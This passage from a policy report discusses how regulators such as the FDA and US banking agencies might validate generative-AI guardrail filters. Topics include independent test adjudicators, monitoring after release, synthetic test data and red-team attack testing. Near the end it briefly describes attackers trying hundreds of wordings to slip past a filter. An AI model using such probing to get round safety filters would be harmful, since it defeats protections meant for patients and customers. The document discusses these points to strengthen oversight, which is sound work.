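Formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away, according to Covington, which notes that the first predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Makers may again have to learn from individual decisions. They have few to learn from, since most of the more than 1,000 AI devices that the FDA has authorised do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A maker can also ask the FDA questions before it applies, as Innolitics did in October 2024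 when it asked whether a language model other than the one in the device could judge the answers in a secondary test set.

### How much evidence commenters want

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all sent the FDA comments on its paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). They disagree about who should produce the evidence and when.

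The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the clearest statement of the business view in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Its members include device makers, developers of general-purpose models and health systems. The Chamber wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs, and objects to broad claims of "competency". It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow running produces reliable enough evidence, and wants the risk criteria to count both unnecessary referrals and missed emergencies.

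These are sensible requests for an emergency filter, which has one narrow task. The examples would help most, because the maker doesn't know whether 15 days of testing on one hospital's advice line would satisfy a reviewer, or whether the FDA would want testing at three hospitals that includes a winter.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also urges the FDA not to presume that tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals. It would instead ask whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a clinical decision. The emergency filter would count as high-risk under this test too, because when it misses a heart attack, no clinician reviews the assistant's advice before the patient decides to stay at home.

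Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to take responsibility for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association calls more generally for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

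The providers are right about the training data, because a clinic that buys the symptom assistant cannot know which descriptions of a heart attack the generator left out. But the company best equipped to run a test also gains most from a good result. It would be reasonable for the maker to pay for the evidence while outsiders hold the test data and decide the labels. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering such a role for independent third parties. Innolitics adds that the FDA would expect the adjudicator to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer, even if the adjudicator were a language model. By that standard, GPT-5-mini would be unlikely to qualify as the judge of a filter it had helped to train.

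Patients' wishes appear most clearly in the responses to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in real use. The request drew more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Patients called for stronger reporting after release, and medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it. Device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules and not add requirements.

This disagreement matters for the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The exchange protects patients only if the monitoring is compulsory, because otherwise makers would get lighter testing before release and no new duties after it. For an emergency filter, the FDA could make authorisation depend on a weekly audit in which independent clinicians read a set number of unflagged messages and report every emergency the filter missed.

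The argument over new requirements is older than the August paper. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, argued that the agency could regulate generative AI with its existing tools, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). A trial like this one gives each side some support. Applying the existing rules is enough to expose most of what *BARRED* lacks, but those rules let the organization seeking validation set some of the pass marks.

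### Developers' shortfalls and gaps in the rules

Developers could close several of the gaps in the table without new rules or live traffic. Mazza and Levi could report misses and false alarms separately, run their health-advice filter on the 5,436 unused items, have outsiders relabel a few hundred training examples, and hire people to attack the filters. They name human feedback as a direction for future work, and relabelling would be a good place to start.

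The bank or device maker has to write the missing monitoring plan, because a plan only makes sense for a particular product. It also has to collect results on live traffic, which a research team without customers cannot do.

Even if developers did everything right, other gaps would remain, most obviously that no regulator says how many misses are too many. Harm varies too much for one limit to suit all guardrails, but regulators could tell companies what to compare their filters with. For open-ended outputs, the FDA is considering a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" as the comparison, according to Innolitics. Suppose nurses on the advice line overlook 4 of 100 confirmed emergencies and the filter overlooks 10. The maker would then have to explain why 10 is acceptable, perhaps because patients who use the assistant at night have no nurse to ask. The bank could similarly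 count how often its human staff stray into investment advice.

There is also no standard for synthetic test data. Innolitics reports that the FDA would allow synthetic data as a supplement in tests on past messages where real data are scarce, but that leaves open how much synthetic data is acceptable. Suppose a filter catches 85 of 100 real emergencies and 882 of 900 synthetic ones. The combined catch rate is 96.7%, even though the filter misses 15% of the real emergencies, because most of the test messages are synthetic. Requiring companies to report the two results separately, and to meet the pass mark on the real messages alone, would prevent this.

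It is unclear whether the rules cover either filter. The bank's filter is built from GPT-4.1-nano, a generative model that *BARRED* turns into a classifier, so whether SR 26-2 covers it depends on how the bank reads footnote 3. The US banking agencies could clarify this with one sentence. The FDA's task is harder because it would have to explain when a safety feature in a wellness app becomes a medical device.

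The rules also barely address attackers. Outcomes analysis under SR 26-2 suits customers who behave as usual, but it would not reveal what happens when somebody tries 300 wordings in one evening. The FDA discusses adversarial prompts in its August paper, which sets no requirements. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, but it does not specify what attack success rate counts as failure. Until regulators describe an adequate attack test, a validator can ask for a fixed one, such as 50 hours by paid attackers who have never met the developers, with a report of every successful attempt.
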